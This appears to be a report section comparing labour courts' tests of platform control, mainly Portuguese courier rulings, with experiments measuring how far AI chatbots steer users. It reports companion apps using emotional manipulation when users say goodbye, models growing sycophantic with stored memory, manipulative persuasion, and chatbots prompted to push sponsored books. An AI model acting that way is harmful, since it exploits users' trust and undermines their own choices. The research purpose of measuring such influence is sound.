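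The weight courts give each factor has also changed over time. Todolí-Signes and Giacumacatos (2025), in *Addressing platform workers' employment misclassification*, a study for the European Labour Authority, report that courts now pay less attention to explicit instructions, fixed timetables and the formal right to refuse tasks, and more to signs that the worker is integrated into the platform's business. These signs include ratings, a standardised service, a company logo on the worker's clothing, and whether the platform handles customers' payments. The change helps courts recognise employers that give no orders. But a logo or a payment system reveals little about whether the app changes what a rider does, so the newer indicators may be worse at measuring the app's influence over workers.

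### Portugal's delivery riders

Portugal comes closest to providing repeated measurements of the same thing, because different judges there have applied one list of criteria to a few very similar delivery apps. Since 1 May 2023, Portuguese law has presumed employment when two of the six criteria on the list are met. Labour inspectors then investigated the delivery platforms and sent 861 reports to public prosecutors, according to Eurofound, and prosecutors took individual couriers' cases to court.

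Portuguese courts disagreed early on about whether the legal presumption of employment applied to older relationships. In October 2024 the Guimarães appeal court held, in *Processo nº 2796/23.2T8VRL.G1* (2024), that the presumption did not cover a courier who had joined the platform in 2020, but it still found an employment contract using the older general indicators. In May 2025 the Supreme Court also found an employment contract, in *Processo nº 1980/23.3T8CTB.C2.S1* (2025), but held that the presumption covers older relationships for anything that happened after the law took effect.

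ECIJA's *Employment contracts on digital platforms* (2025) reports that on 28 May 2025 the Supreme Court recognised a Glovo courier as a permanent employee and found that the platform met five of the six criteria. Eurofound (2025), in an entry dated 1 July that may describe the same judgment, reports that both lower courts had accepted that there were signs of employment but thought Glovo had proved enough to rebut the presumption of employment. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, pointing to the courier's integration into Glovo's "algorithmic organisation", the location tracking, the customer ratings and Glovo's power to deactivate the account. Couriers also had to follow a set procedure when a customer was absent, which included waiting ten minutes. The court gave little weight to the fee the courier paid to use the platform, because companies often use such clauses to disguise employment.

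The Supreme Court went further in October 2025, in *Processo nº 30191/23.6T8LSB.L1.S1* (2025). It held that the criteria on pay and on direction and supervision were enough to trigger the presumption, and that Glovo then had to prove the courier worked with real autonomy. On the same day, the Évora appeal court found at least five criteria met in *Processo nº 3923/23.5T8FAR.E2* (2025). Seven weeks later, in *Processo nº 29935/23.0T8LSB.L1-4* (2025), the Lisbon appeal court unanimously found that the facts in its case did not trigger the presumption and concluded that there was no employment relationship.

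The table shows how some of these cases fared in the courts. It also includes two Glovo couriers from Viseu, whose wins the Coimbra appeal court upheld (Lusa, *Portugal*, 2025), and an Uber Eats case that the Supreme Court sent back in January 2026 (*Processo nº 4250/23.3T8VFX. L2. S1*, 2026).

| Source | First instance | Appeal court | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lusa, two Glovo couriers | Employees | Employees | – |
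| Tribunal da Relação de Guimarães, October 2024 | Not an employee | Employee | – |
| Tribunal da Relação de Évora, October 2025 | Not an employee | Employee | – |
| Tribunal da Relação de Lisboa, December 2025 | Not an employee | Not an employee | – |
| Eurofound, Glovo courier | Not an employee | Not an employee | Employee |
| Supremo Tribunal de Justiça, Glovo, October 2025 | Not an employee | Not an employee | Employee |
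| Supremo Tribunal de Justiça, Uber Eats, January 2026 | Employee | Not an employee (one dissent) | Sent back for more facts |

The first two levels of court agreed in five of these eight cases. In both Glovo cases that went to the Supreme Court, it overruled both lower courts, which had agreed with each other. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often Portuguese courts agree, and disputed cases are more likely to be appealed. But in these cases, a statutory list with a numerical threshold did not produce uniform results, even when judges assessed the same courier.

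The Portuguese cases also complicate Hiessl's finding about undisputed facts, because the judges disagreed about which facts to collect as well as how to weigh them. The January ruling was at least the second in which the Supreme Court asked for more facts about Uber Eats. ECIJA reports that in June 2025 the court found that the lower courts lacked essential information on matters such as exclusivity and whether couriers could combine the work with other jobs. Yet in another Uber Eats case, the Tribunal da Relação de Évora held that it was irrelevant whether couriers worked exclusively for the platform or depended on it economically.

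According to Chambers' *Employment 2025* (2025), a guide for legal practitioners, Portuguese courts also often ruled against employment where couriers could pass tasks to someone else. By contrast, Hießl described the recognition of platform workers in Spain as "remarkably stable" by early 2022, after the country's Supreme Court had ruled on Glovo. Portugal's Supreme Court may eventually bring similar stability, though the government has announced a review of the law.

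### Predicting a court's decision

Canadian courts' decisions were largely predictable, even though courts weigh the same facts so differently. In *The Use of AI in Legal Systems*, Cohen and colleagues (2023) had law students label the facts of decided cases and score the strength of each factor. They then trained several machine-learning models to predict whether the court had found an employee or an independent contractor. Davidov reports in *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem* that the models were right in 85% to 93% of Canadian cases and a somewhat smaller share of Californian ones. After the researchers removed cases with missing information, accuracy reached 96% with a random forest, which combines the answers of many simple decision trees.

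Davidov, a labour law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, concludes that lawyers and judges apply a hidden "formula" to familiar facts. They may say they are judging the whole picture, but in most cases they give each factor a weight that can be predicted from earlier rulings. Some of the models' few mistakes were unrelated to those weights and involved people such as interns and company directors, for whom courts first ask a different question.

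High accuracy is less informative when one outcome is much more common than the others. A program that always predicted "employee" would have been right in more than three quarters of the European platform cases in Hiessl's 2022 count. Davidov cites a model that predicted with 97% accuracy whether the European Court of Human Rights would admit certain applications, but that court declares a large majority of applications inadmissible. It would be useful to know how much better a model does than always guessing the most common outcome.

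A more serious problem is that the students took the facts from the case law. A judge who has decided that a courier is an employee will probably write at length about the tracking and briefly about the courier's other jobs. A model can then predict the outcome from the judge's emphasis. Accurate predictions show that judges' conclusions fit their descriptions of the facts, but two judges might describe the same courier differently. To test that, researchers would have to give several judges the same raw evidence, collect their answers before any of them wrote a judgment, and compare them.

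Davidov argues that a model should do better on ordinary working relationships than on published judgments, which contain an unusual share of hard cases. Lawyers advise clients not to litigate hopeless cases, and parties tend to settle the easy ones. This selection also makes courts look less consistent than they would if they judged every working relationship.

### Davidov's proposal

Davidov proposes using such predictions before anyone goes to court. In a 2015 survey of about 36,000 workers in the EU, 32% of self-employed people without staff appeared to be misclassified. Davidov attributes this to companies' power, in practice, to choose a worker's status at the start. That status stands unless the worker sues, which few can afford to do.

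Under the proposal, every business would have to treat a worker as an employee unless a government system had authorised it to do otherwise. The business would answer questions about how the work is really done and face penalties for false answers. The system would compare the answers with past cases and immediately grant permission if it was at least 51% certain that a court would classify the worker as an independent contractor, or refuse it if not.

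The business would also receive the probability and an explanation of which outcome each fact supported. If the system granted permission, the worker would get a copy and could confidentially ask for a new assessment based on their own version of the facts. Either side could still go to court, where the judge would give the prediction no weight. Experts would check a random sample of the system's decisions and every decision that a court later overruled.

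Davidov acknowledges several risks. A system trained on old cases may misjudge a new kind of work, and the law may stop developing if too few disputes reach a judge. The German crowdworker case illustrates both. A model trained on earlier German rulings would probably have produced the same result as the two Munich courts, because the Federal Labour Court used new reasoning to reach its decision. Like the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, judges may also defer to the software, even if the law requires them to ignore its prediction. Critics have already faulted CEST, the tool that Britain's tax authority uses to determine employment status for tax.

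An evaluation of AI systems could borrow parts of this design, such as reporting a probability and requiring an explanation of each factor. But a system with this design predicts how a court would rule, so even a perfectly accurate one would repeat any mistakes courts make. For example, it would give too much weight to substitution clauses if judges do.

### How platforms changed once courts had tested them

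According to Hießl, large platform companies usually appealed as far as possible while repeatedly amending their terms. By the time the highest court ruled, the company could say that the judgment described an app it no longer used.

The changes platforms made often matched the tests' indicators of control. Some platforms turned mandatory rules on clothing, equipment or routes into voluntary guidelines. Deliveroo let riders log in freely instead of booking shifts. In Spain, where a 2021 law presumes that delivery riders are employees, Glovo let riders set their own price instead of employing most of them. Unions estimated that 15,000 riders were still wrongly classified as self-employed, even after authorities had ordered Glovo to pay at least €35 million in fines and compensation.

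Some of these changes can give workers real freedom, whatever the company's reason for making them, but others may change little. For example, if riders are allowed to raise their fee but lose the order to someone cheaper whenever they do, competition limits their fee much as the platform's price cap did.

Courts did not always accept the new terms. A Dutch court held that Deliveroo had been an employer throughout, and the Swiss Federal Court found in 2022 that Uber was still an employer after its changes. The judges could do this because their tests were open-ended. Davidov argues that a precise rule would be easier to evade. If the law classed anyone who worked 20 hours a week for one client as an employee, companies could avoid the rule by offering 19 hours.

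Davidov's argument implies a trade-off for any published indicator of AI influence. Testers would get the same answer from a precise indicator, such as whether a companion app messages a user after two days of silence, but a developer could pass by waiting three days. A broad indicator, such as whether the app pressures absent users, would be harder to evade but would probably produce the kind of disagreement found in Portugal. Measuring users' behaviour directly would help with both problems. If users returned just as often after the developer removed the message, either the message had never influenced them or something else in the app had replaced it.

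## How much do people do what AI systems suggest?

An employer's instructions matter because workers carry them out. AI systems mostly make suggestions, so the closest counterpart to an employer's power to instruct is the effect of a suggestion on what people do. Counting how many people follow suggestions does not measure this effect, because some of them would have done the same thing anyway. The labour courts never had evidence of what workers would have done otherwise. Researchers can get such evidence for AI systems by giving some people a suggestion and others a different one or none.

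AI evaluations rarely make this comparison. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for AI ethics and found that only about a quarter covered the interaction between users and a system's output. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that most benchmarks test what a system can do and reveal little about how using it affects people.

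### Dahl's measure of power

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all comply, but he has no power over them, because they were already driving on the right. A police officer who makes the same drivers turn off the road does have power over them.

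Dahl turned this into a subtraction. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B acts when A asks, and *p*₂ the probability that B acts when A does not ask. The amount of power, which he called *M* after the German word *Macht*, is:

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Dahl's example was a student named Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely recommends the book and the chance is still 1%, he has no power over Jones's holiday reading. If he threatens to fail Jones and the chance rises to 99%, *M* is 0.98. Dahl and Jones are the same in both cases, so the measure describes a particular means of influence, not a person's power in general. It also quantifies the difference between advice and an instruction backed by a sanction.

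Suppose a chatbot helps people choose among several savings accounts, one of them good and another bad:

| Account | Choose it when the chatbot suggests it | Choose it unaided | Effect of the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Bad | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

People follow the good suggestion more often, but the bad suggestion changes more decisions. A company that logged only how often users accepted its chatbot's suggestions would wrongly conclude that the good suggestion had more influence.

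*M* can also be negative. Dahl imagined a son who would have stayed home to mow the lawn, but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow it. Similarly, if a chatbot's advice reliably annoyed people into doing the opposite, its acceptance rate would be near zero even though it had a good deal of influence.

Dahl also required A's attempt to come before B's response, which is hard to check with a chatbot. In his example, a company president announces new policies and the top officials comply at once, but every policy turns out to have come from the head of the sales department. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their job may hint that they want to. If the chatbot recommends leaving and they leave, the transcript will look as if they obeyed it, even though they already planned to leave. The chatbot may still have made them more certain.

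Dahl saw no valid way to combine different kinds of power into a single scale. He could get ten students to attend a Friday afternoon exam, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought any answer about who had more power would be arbitrary. An overall "influence score" for an AI system would have the same problem. One chatbot might slightly change what millions of people eat for lunch, while another might persuade a few hundred to stop taking their medicine. These cases differ in the number of people, the size of the effect and the kind of decision, and there is no formula for weighing these against each other.

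### Performative power

A related measure comes from computer scientists who wanted to help competition authorities. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, asked how far a firm could change what its users do by changing its algorithm. Let *z*(*u*) be what user *u* does now, and *z*(*u*, *f*) what the same user would do if the firm made the change *f*. For *n* users, performative power is:

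*P* = max over *f* of (1/*n*) × Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*))]

Here "dist" is the distance between the two outcomes, such as a difference in minutes watched. E averages over chance, and Σ adds up the users. In words, the formula takes every change the firm could make, works out how far each would move the average user, and keeps the largest result. (The original has a supremum instead of a maximum, to cover cases where no single change is the largest.)

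Suppose a video platform could change its recommendations in three ways, which would shift the time an average viewer spends on political videos by 5, 10 or 40 minutes a week. The platform's performative power is 40 minutes, the largest of these shifts, even if it never makes any of the changes. Performative power is very close to steering power. The French courts are similarly interested in powers that a company has but does not use.

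The distance also prevents opposite effects from cancelling out. If a change makes one viewer watch ten minutes more and another ten minutes less, the average viewing time stays the same, but the formula records a shift of ten minutes. This matters for chatbots because they can push each user in a different direction, and a tester who looked only at users' average opinion could miss these shifts.

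Competition lawyers needed a measure like performative power because their usual measures assume that firms sell products at a price. The Lerner index, for example, compares a firm's price with its costs, which is little help with a free video site. Market share is also misleading where people can open accounts on several platforms for free. Measuring performative power requires neither prices nor a definition of the market, but investigators must choose which users, behaviour and possible changes to examine. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the research, notes that the measure's legal relevance depends on those choices.

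Hardt and colleagues also used a simple mathematical model to work out what increases or reduces this power. The model describes people who change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from a firm's algorithm, as video makers do to rank higher. They will accept only as much trouble as the service is worth to them beyond their next best option, so better alternatives reduce the firm's power. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, competition can reduce that power to zero. A monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power.

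Lord Leggatt reasoned similarly when he asked whether Uber's London drivers could realistically have worked for a rival app. But the people in the model are rational and compare their options. Someone who has confided in one companion app for a year may not see another as a substitute, so having many chatbots on the market does not guarantee that each has little power.

A high score does not mean that anyone has been harmed. Hardt and colleagues distinguish power from harm and suggest using the measure to identify situations that deserve investigation. A navigation app that could reroute a million drivers has a great deal of power, but the rerouting may only help them avoid traffic jams.

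### An experiment with search results

Performative power is the largest effect a firm could have through any change it might make. Nobody can test every such change, but the measured effect of one shows that the firm's power is at least that large. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used this reasoning to study Google and Bing without the companies' help.

The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results before the page appeared. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap the top result with the second or third, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. The researchers recorded about 57,000 clicks by 85 people over five months, nearly all on Google.

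People clicked on Google's top result in 43% of searches when it appeared first and in 24% when it appeared second. In Dahl's terms, the top position added 19 percentage points to the same link's click rate. The link lost more than half its clicks when it moved down two places. People also took some account of quality, since Google's top result drew more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension put them there.

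The experiment followed a case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The Commission had relied on an analysis of how a result's position affects clicks, which Google attacked as methodologically flawed. The experiment found an effect about as large as one the Commission had reported for British users. Unlike the gig-work cases, this competition dispute was partly about how much the software changed people's behaviour.

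Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited participants personally or by email and told them what the study was for. They discarded each person's first four days of clicks to reduce the effect of that knowledge. The results cover single clicks, so they do not show whether anyone bought something different or came to prefer another shop. A similar extension could reorder the options a chatbot lists, including sponsored ones, and record which ones people choose.

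### Accepting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles with known answers, whereas with a search engine it is often unclear which choice is right. Each puzzle also has a wrong answer that feels right. In the first experiment, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one to each puzzle, with a short explanation.

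Participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time. This is the most striking number in the experiment, but it is not a measure of influence. The wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give unaided, so some participants would have made the same mistake alone. Accuracy is more informative:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
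| Chatbot available, gives the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, gives the wrong answer | 31.5% |

A faulty chatbot reduced accuracy by 14.3 points compared with no chatbot, and by 39.5 points compared with an accurate one. The smaller figure is the harm from adding a faulty chatbot. The larger one is closer to a measure of steering power, because it shows how far someone who controlled the chatbot could shift people's answers by switching its output.

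The 39.5-point figure understates the effect on people who asked for help, because participants opened the chat on only about 54% of the puzzles. If the chatbot affected accuracy only on those puzzles, switching its answer changed accuracy on them by about 74 points (39.5 ÷ 0.536).

The chatbot largely determined the answers of the people who used it, even though they could ignore it and no one penalized them for disagreeing. A labour court looking for sanctions would have found none. People with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of its answers were wrong.

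In a second experiment with 485 people, those who had only 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice about as often as those without a time limit (72.3% against 74.6%). A third experiment added immediate feedback and payments for correct answers, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy. These results resemble those of the radiologists and clinicians who followed wrong recommendations in their own fields. But each puzzle experiment lasted a single session, and the puzzles had no bearing on the participants' lives. People might check more carefully before signing a mortgage, or learn over several weeks that a particular chatbot is unreliable.

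### Following personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied decisions outside the laboratory. They had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. More than 60% said they had acted on the advice even when the researchers' software rated its stakes as high or very high.

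These numbers can't be used in Dahl's formula because the two groups received different advice. In the control group, 59.5% also reported following advice, a difference of 16 points from the other group, but their advice came from a chat about hobbies. Knowing that someone took up watercolours after that chat doesn't help us estimate how many people with back pain would have started walking more without a chatbot. The study shows that people readily report following personal advice, but it didn't measure how much of it they would have followed anyway.

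The researchers in the study randomly gave some chatbots access to participants' personal details, which raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. This is a small causal effect of personalisation, but only on what people said they did. They may have misremembered or wanted to seem cooperative.

A modified version of the study could measure what is missing. Before the conversation, each participant would list several steps they might take, such as seeing a doctor, joining a gym or changing desks. The researchers would randomly choose which steps the chatbot recommends, and later check which ones the participant took. Dahl's *M* would be the difference between how often participants took the recommended steps and how often they took the others. Choosing at random would also reduce the problem of users hinting at the answer they want. For ethical reasons, every step on the list would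 have to be harmless.

Whether people accept advice depends partly on its quality. *Tailored to you* (2026), a long-term study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly. Bad reasons may be easier to spot in a moral argument than in a puzzle designed to mislead.

### Persuasion

Many more people have taken part in experiments on political persuasion. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes one series that had over 76,000 participants and tested 19 models on more than 700 issues. These studies usually do have a proper counterfactual, because a control group talks about something else.

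*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and humans persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI systems moved agreement by about 13 points and ordinary members of the public moved it by 4.7. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes.

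The AI systems normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

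An evaluation based on the courts' indicators would need a test like this one, in which the researchers changed an observable feature and measured whether people responded differently. The feature that mattered here was how much and how fast the system wrote, and none of the legal lists includes it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested effects on people's actions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21p per person and the canvassers by about 7p.

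### Does the influence last?

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. A median of ten months after the political conversations, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment had another chance to donate about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect.

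Researchers therefore can't infer much from a single conversation about how a chatbot affects someone who talks to it every day. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people converse with AI. Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations would not give a reliable total, because the tenth conversation may only repeat arguments the person has already heard, or it may renew an effect that was about to fade.

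A longer experiment could test this. For several weeks, one group would use a chatbot that argued for one side of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, while a control group used the same chatbot without the arguments. A third group would have a single, openly persuasive conversation. The topic would matter, because people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot but often return to a relationship or an illness.

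| Study | Comparison | Difference | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendler-Dünner and colleagues | Same link in first or second place | 19 points in clicks | Immediately |
| Shaw and Nave | Right or wrong answer from the chatbot | 39.5 points in accuracy | Immediately |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice or hobby chat | 16 points in reported advice-following | After 2–3 weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, attitudes | AI persuasion or neutral chat | 12.9 points, then 1.9 | Immediately, then after a median of 10 months |
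| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | AI fundraising or neutral chat | 21p of £1, then no detectable effect | Immediately, then after about 4.5 months |

Most of these differences are in percentage points, but ranking the systems by them would be a mistake, because a point of accuracy on a puzzle is not equivalent to a point of agreement with a tax policy. Dahl objected to a single scale for this reason.

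Fading also matters less for decisions that are hard to reverse. Someone who donates money or resigns on a chatbot's advice may change their mind a week later, but the money has still been given away, and they may not get the job back. For decisions like these, a tester should track the consequences as well as the belief that led to them.

### Manipulative techniques and their effects

Persuasion with facts and arguments is often harmless, so some researchers look specifically for manipulation, such as playing on fear or guilt. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) from how far it changes what people believe and do (efficacy). The experiments involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health.

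The model used manipulative techniques when the researchers prompted it to, and was able to change participants' beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used the techniques did not consistently predict how well they worked. Results also differed between subjects and countries.

This is the most direct evidence so far against relying on a count of indicators. Scoring AI systems by the number of pressure tactics in their transcripts would roughly match how the Belgian and Portuguese lists treat platforms. The score would describe a system's conduct, which may be worth regulating in itself, but one system could score higher than another while influencing people less. A good result for financial advice in one country also would not show that the same model is safe for health advice in another.

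### When users hand over their judgment

Experiments usually assign people a topic, but the most worrying conversations may be ones that users start themselves. *Who's in Charge?*, the study that described users asking what they "should" do, came from Anthropic, which develops Claude. The researchers used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' picture of reality, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values.

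Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships or their way of life. Some users had Claude write entire personal messages and appeared to send them word for word. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so a developer that trained its models to earn high ratings could unintentionally encourage the behaviour.

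A rate below one in a thousand makes a severe case unlikely in any one conversation, but a large service could still have many. At one in a thousand, a chatbot with ten million conversations a day would have 10,000 severe cases daily.

The conversations were real, an advantage over every experiment in the table, but there was no control group. A user who sends Claude's message to an estranged sister might otherwise have written something similar, asked a friend, or sent nothing. Transcripts also usually end before the consequences begin. Records like these are better for choosing where to experiment. Researchers could recruit people facing such a decision, randomly assign them an assistant that either gives a verdict or helps them weigh the options, and ask both groups a few months later what they did and whether they still agree with that choice.

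## Do AI systems watch, penalise or restrict the people who use them?

Some AI systems do all three, but the evidence is much better for restricted choice than for the other two. In a randomised experiment, shopping chatbots told to promote certain books led most people to pick one of them, apparently in part by playing down the alternatives. Companion apps pressure people who say goodbye, which resembles a sanction and keeps them talking a little longer. The evidence is weakest for supervision. Assistants store a great deal of information about their users, and this can change their answers, but researchers have rarely measured how those changes affect people.

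### Memory as supervision

An assistant's memory feature, which carries information about the user from one conversation to the next, is its closest equivalent to a ride-hailing app's records of its drivers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined ChatGPT's memory and found that it can cover how people think and feel as well as who they are. One entry records that a named user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. This is more intimate than a driver's acceptance rate, and it comes from what users themselves tell the chatbot.

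Courts disagree about whether monitoring counts as control if it has no consequences. For an assistant, the first consequence to look for is a change in its answers. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without information from those conversations, and counted how often the models failed to point out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

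A short profile of the student, like those that memory features produce, made three of the models more agreeable. The increase was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

Some of the change had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers gave the models invented conversations instead, Llama 4 Scout still became 15% more agreeable and Gemini 9%. A tester who only switched memory on and off would wrongly attribute all the change to the stored profile. A third condition, in which the assistant receives another user's memory, would separate the effect of knowing this user from the effect of having any history.

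*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, found a similar shift towards deferential and agreeable language. The more sophisticated the memory system, the more it tended to over-personalise its answers.

Monitoring at work has almost the opposite effect. Uber used acceptance rates to make drivers do what the company wanted, while memory made these models defer to the user. The models may still influence people. For example, a user who is told they were right in a quarrel may decide not to apologise.

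There is little evidence on that second step. Luettgau and colleagues found that access to personal details slightly raised the share of people who said they had followed a chatbot's advice. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults in which only some of the chatbots had access to earlier conversations. Participants found those chatbots no more engaging, likeable or helpful than the others.

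None of these experiments tested whether an assistant treats people worse for not complying, which is the consequence that would matter most to a labour court. A tester could check this with simulated users. Half would accept the assistant's advice in one session and half would reject it, and all would make the same request the next day. If those who rejected the advice got colder or less complete answers, the assistant's records would be affecting users much as an acceptance rate affects a driver.

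The same method would work for inferred mood. A tester could use two accounts, one with a cheerful history and one with a despondent history, to ask for the same product, then compare the prices and sales pitches each received.

### What happens when users say goodbye

An assistant could make it harder for a user to refuse by repeating a question until the user gives in, or by withholding help. Researchers have mostly studied a different kind of refusal, in which the user of a companion app tries to leave.

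In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so the people most involved with an app are also the most likely to say they are leaving.

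The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and sent a goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out." The researchers classified the replies and found emotional manipulation in 59% of those from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The researchers' average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31%.

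The pressure came after only four exchanges, so it does not depend on a long relationship. The audit cannot show whether the companies intended it, but Lord Leggatt's reasoning about Uber suggests that their intent matters less than the position the pressure puts the user in.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

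| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit that used this tactic | Average time participants stayed |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | – | 16 seconds |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Demand for an answer before the user goes | 20% | 55 seconds |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds |
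| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one. The most effective reply withheld a piece of information, much as Uber's app withheld the destination, without making a threat or expressing hurt. A test that scored replies by how coercive they sounded would rank the reply about grabbing the user's arm first, although it kept people for about half a minute less than the most effective one. Counting how often each tactic occurred would be no better, since the two most common tactics had the smallest effects.

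Curiosity explained much of the effect of the unfinished message, while anger at the other replies led people to write back, often briefly. Participants did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of conversations that continued after the goodbye, three quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, including one who answered the chatbot's pleas with "You have been more than enough."

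The experiment is good evidence that these replies delay people, but even the most effective kind delayed them by less than a minute and a half on average. The researchers had also told participants when to say goodbye, so participants weren't leaving for reasons of their own, such as going to bed. The experiment doesn't show whether such replies make people use an app more over several months, and they could have the opposite effect. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app.

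### Attachment and the cost of leaving

An AI companion that says goodbye politely may still be hard to give up. Kirk and colleagues studied this by adjusting a model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The more relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

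People who used the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 percentage points. Sadness increased over the month in all groups, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Participants also came to enjoy the chatbot less. They initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. After four weeks, the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

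Attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking versions, not the warmest ones. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored 0.28 on a scale where 0 was the unadjusted model and 1 was the warmest version in the trial.

Attachment makes it harder to leave, but it is not a sanction unless someone uses that difficulty to secure compliance. Losing touch with a friend also makes people sad, without being a sanction. The German court similarly held that a worker's dependence on the income was not enough to show control. A tester should therefore record attachment separately, as something that would make a sanction more powerful, because a companion that turns cold after an argument can hurt only someone who cares how it behaves.

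Researchers could measure how hard it is to leave an AI assistant by offering users different sums to give it up for a week and counting how many accept each offer. They could let half of the users take their stored memory to a rival assistant. If those users accepted less money than the others, the difference would show how much the memory had made switching harder.

### Sponsored products

A driver who has eight seconds to answer a trip request and can't see the destination has no real choice. An AI assistant can similarly restrict a user's choice by leaving out options, describing them badly or asking the wrong questions.

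In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, which they expected to receive. Some used a search engine and others a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, without telling most participants. Participants who chose at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

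| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
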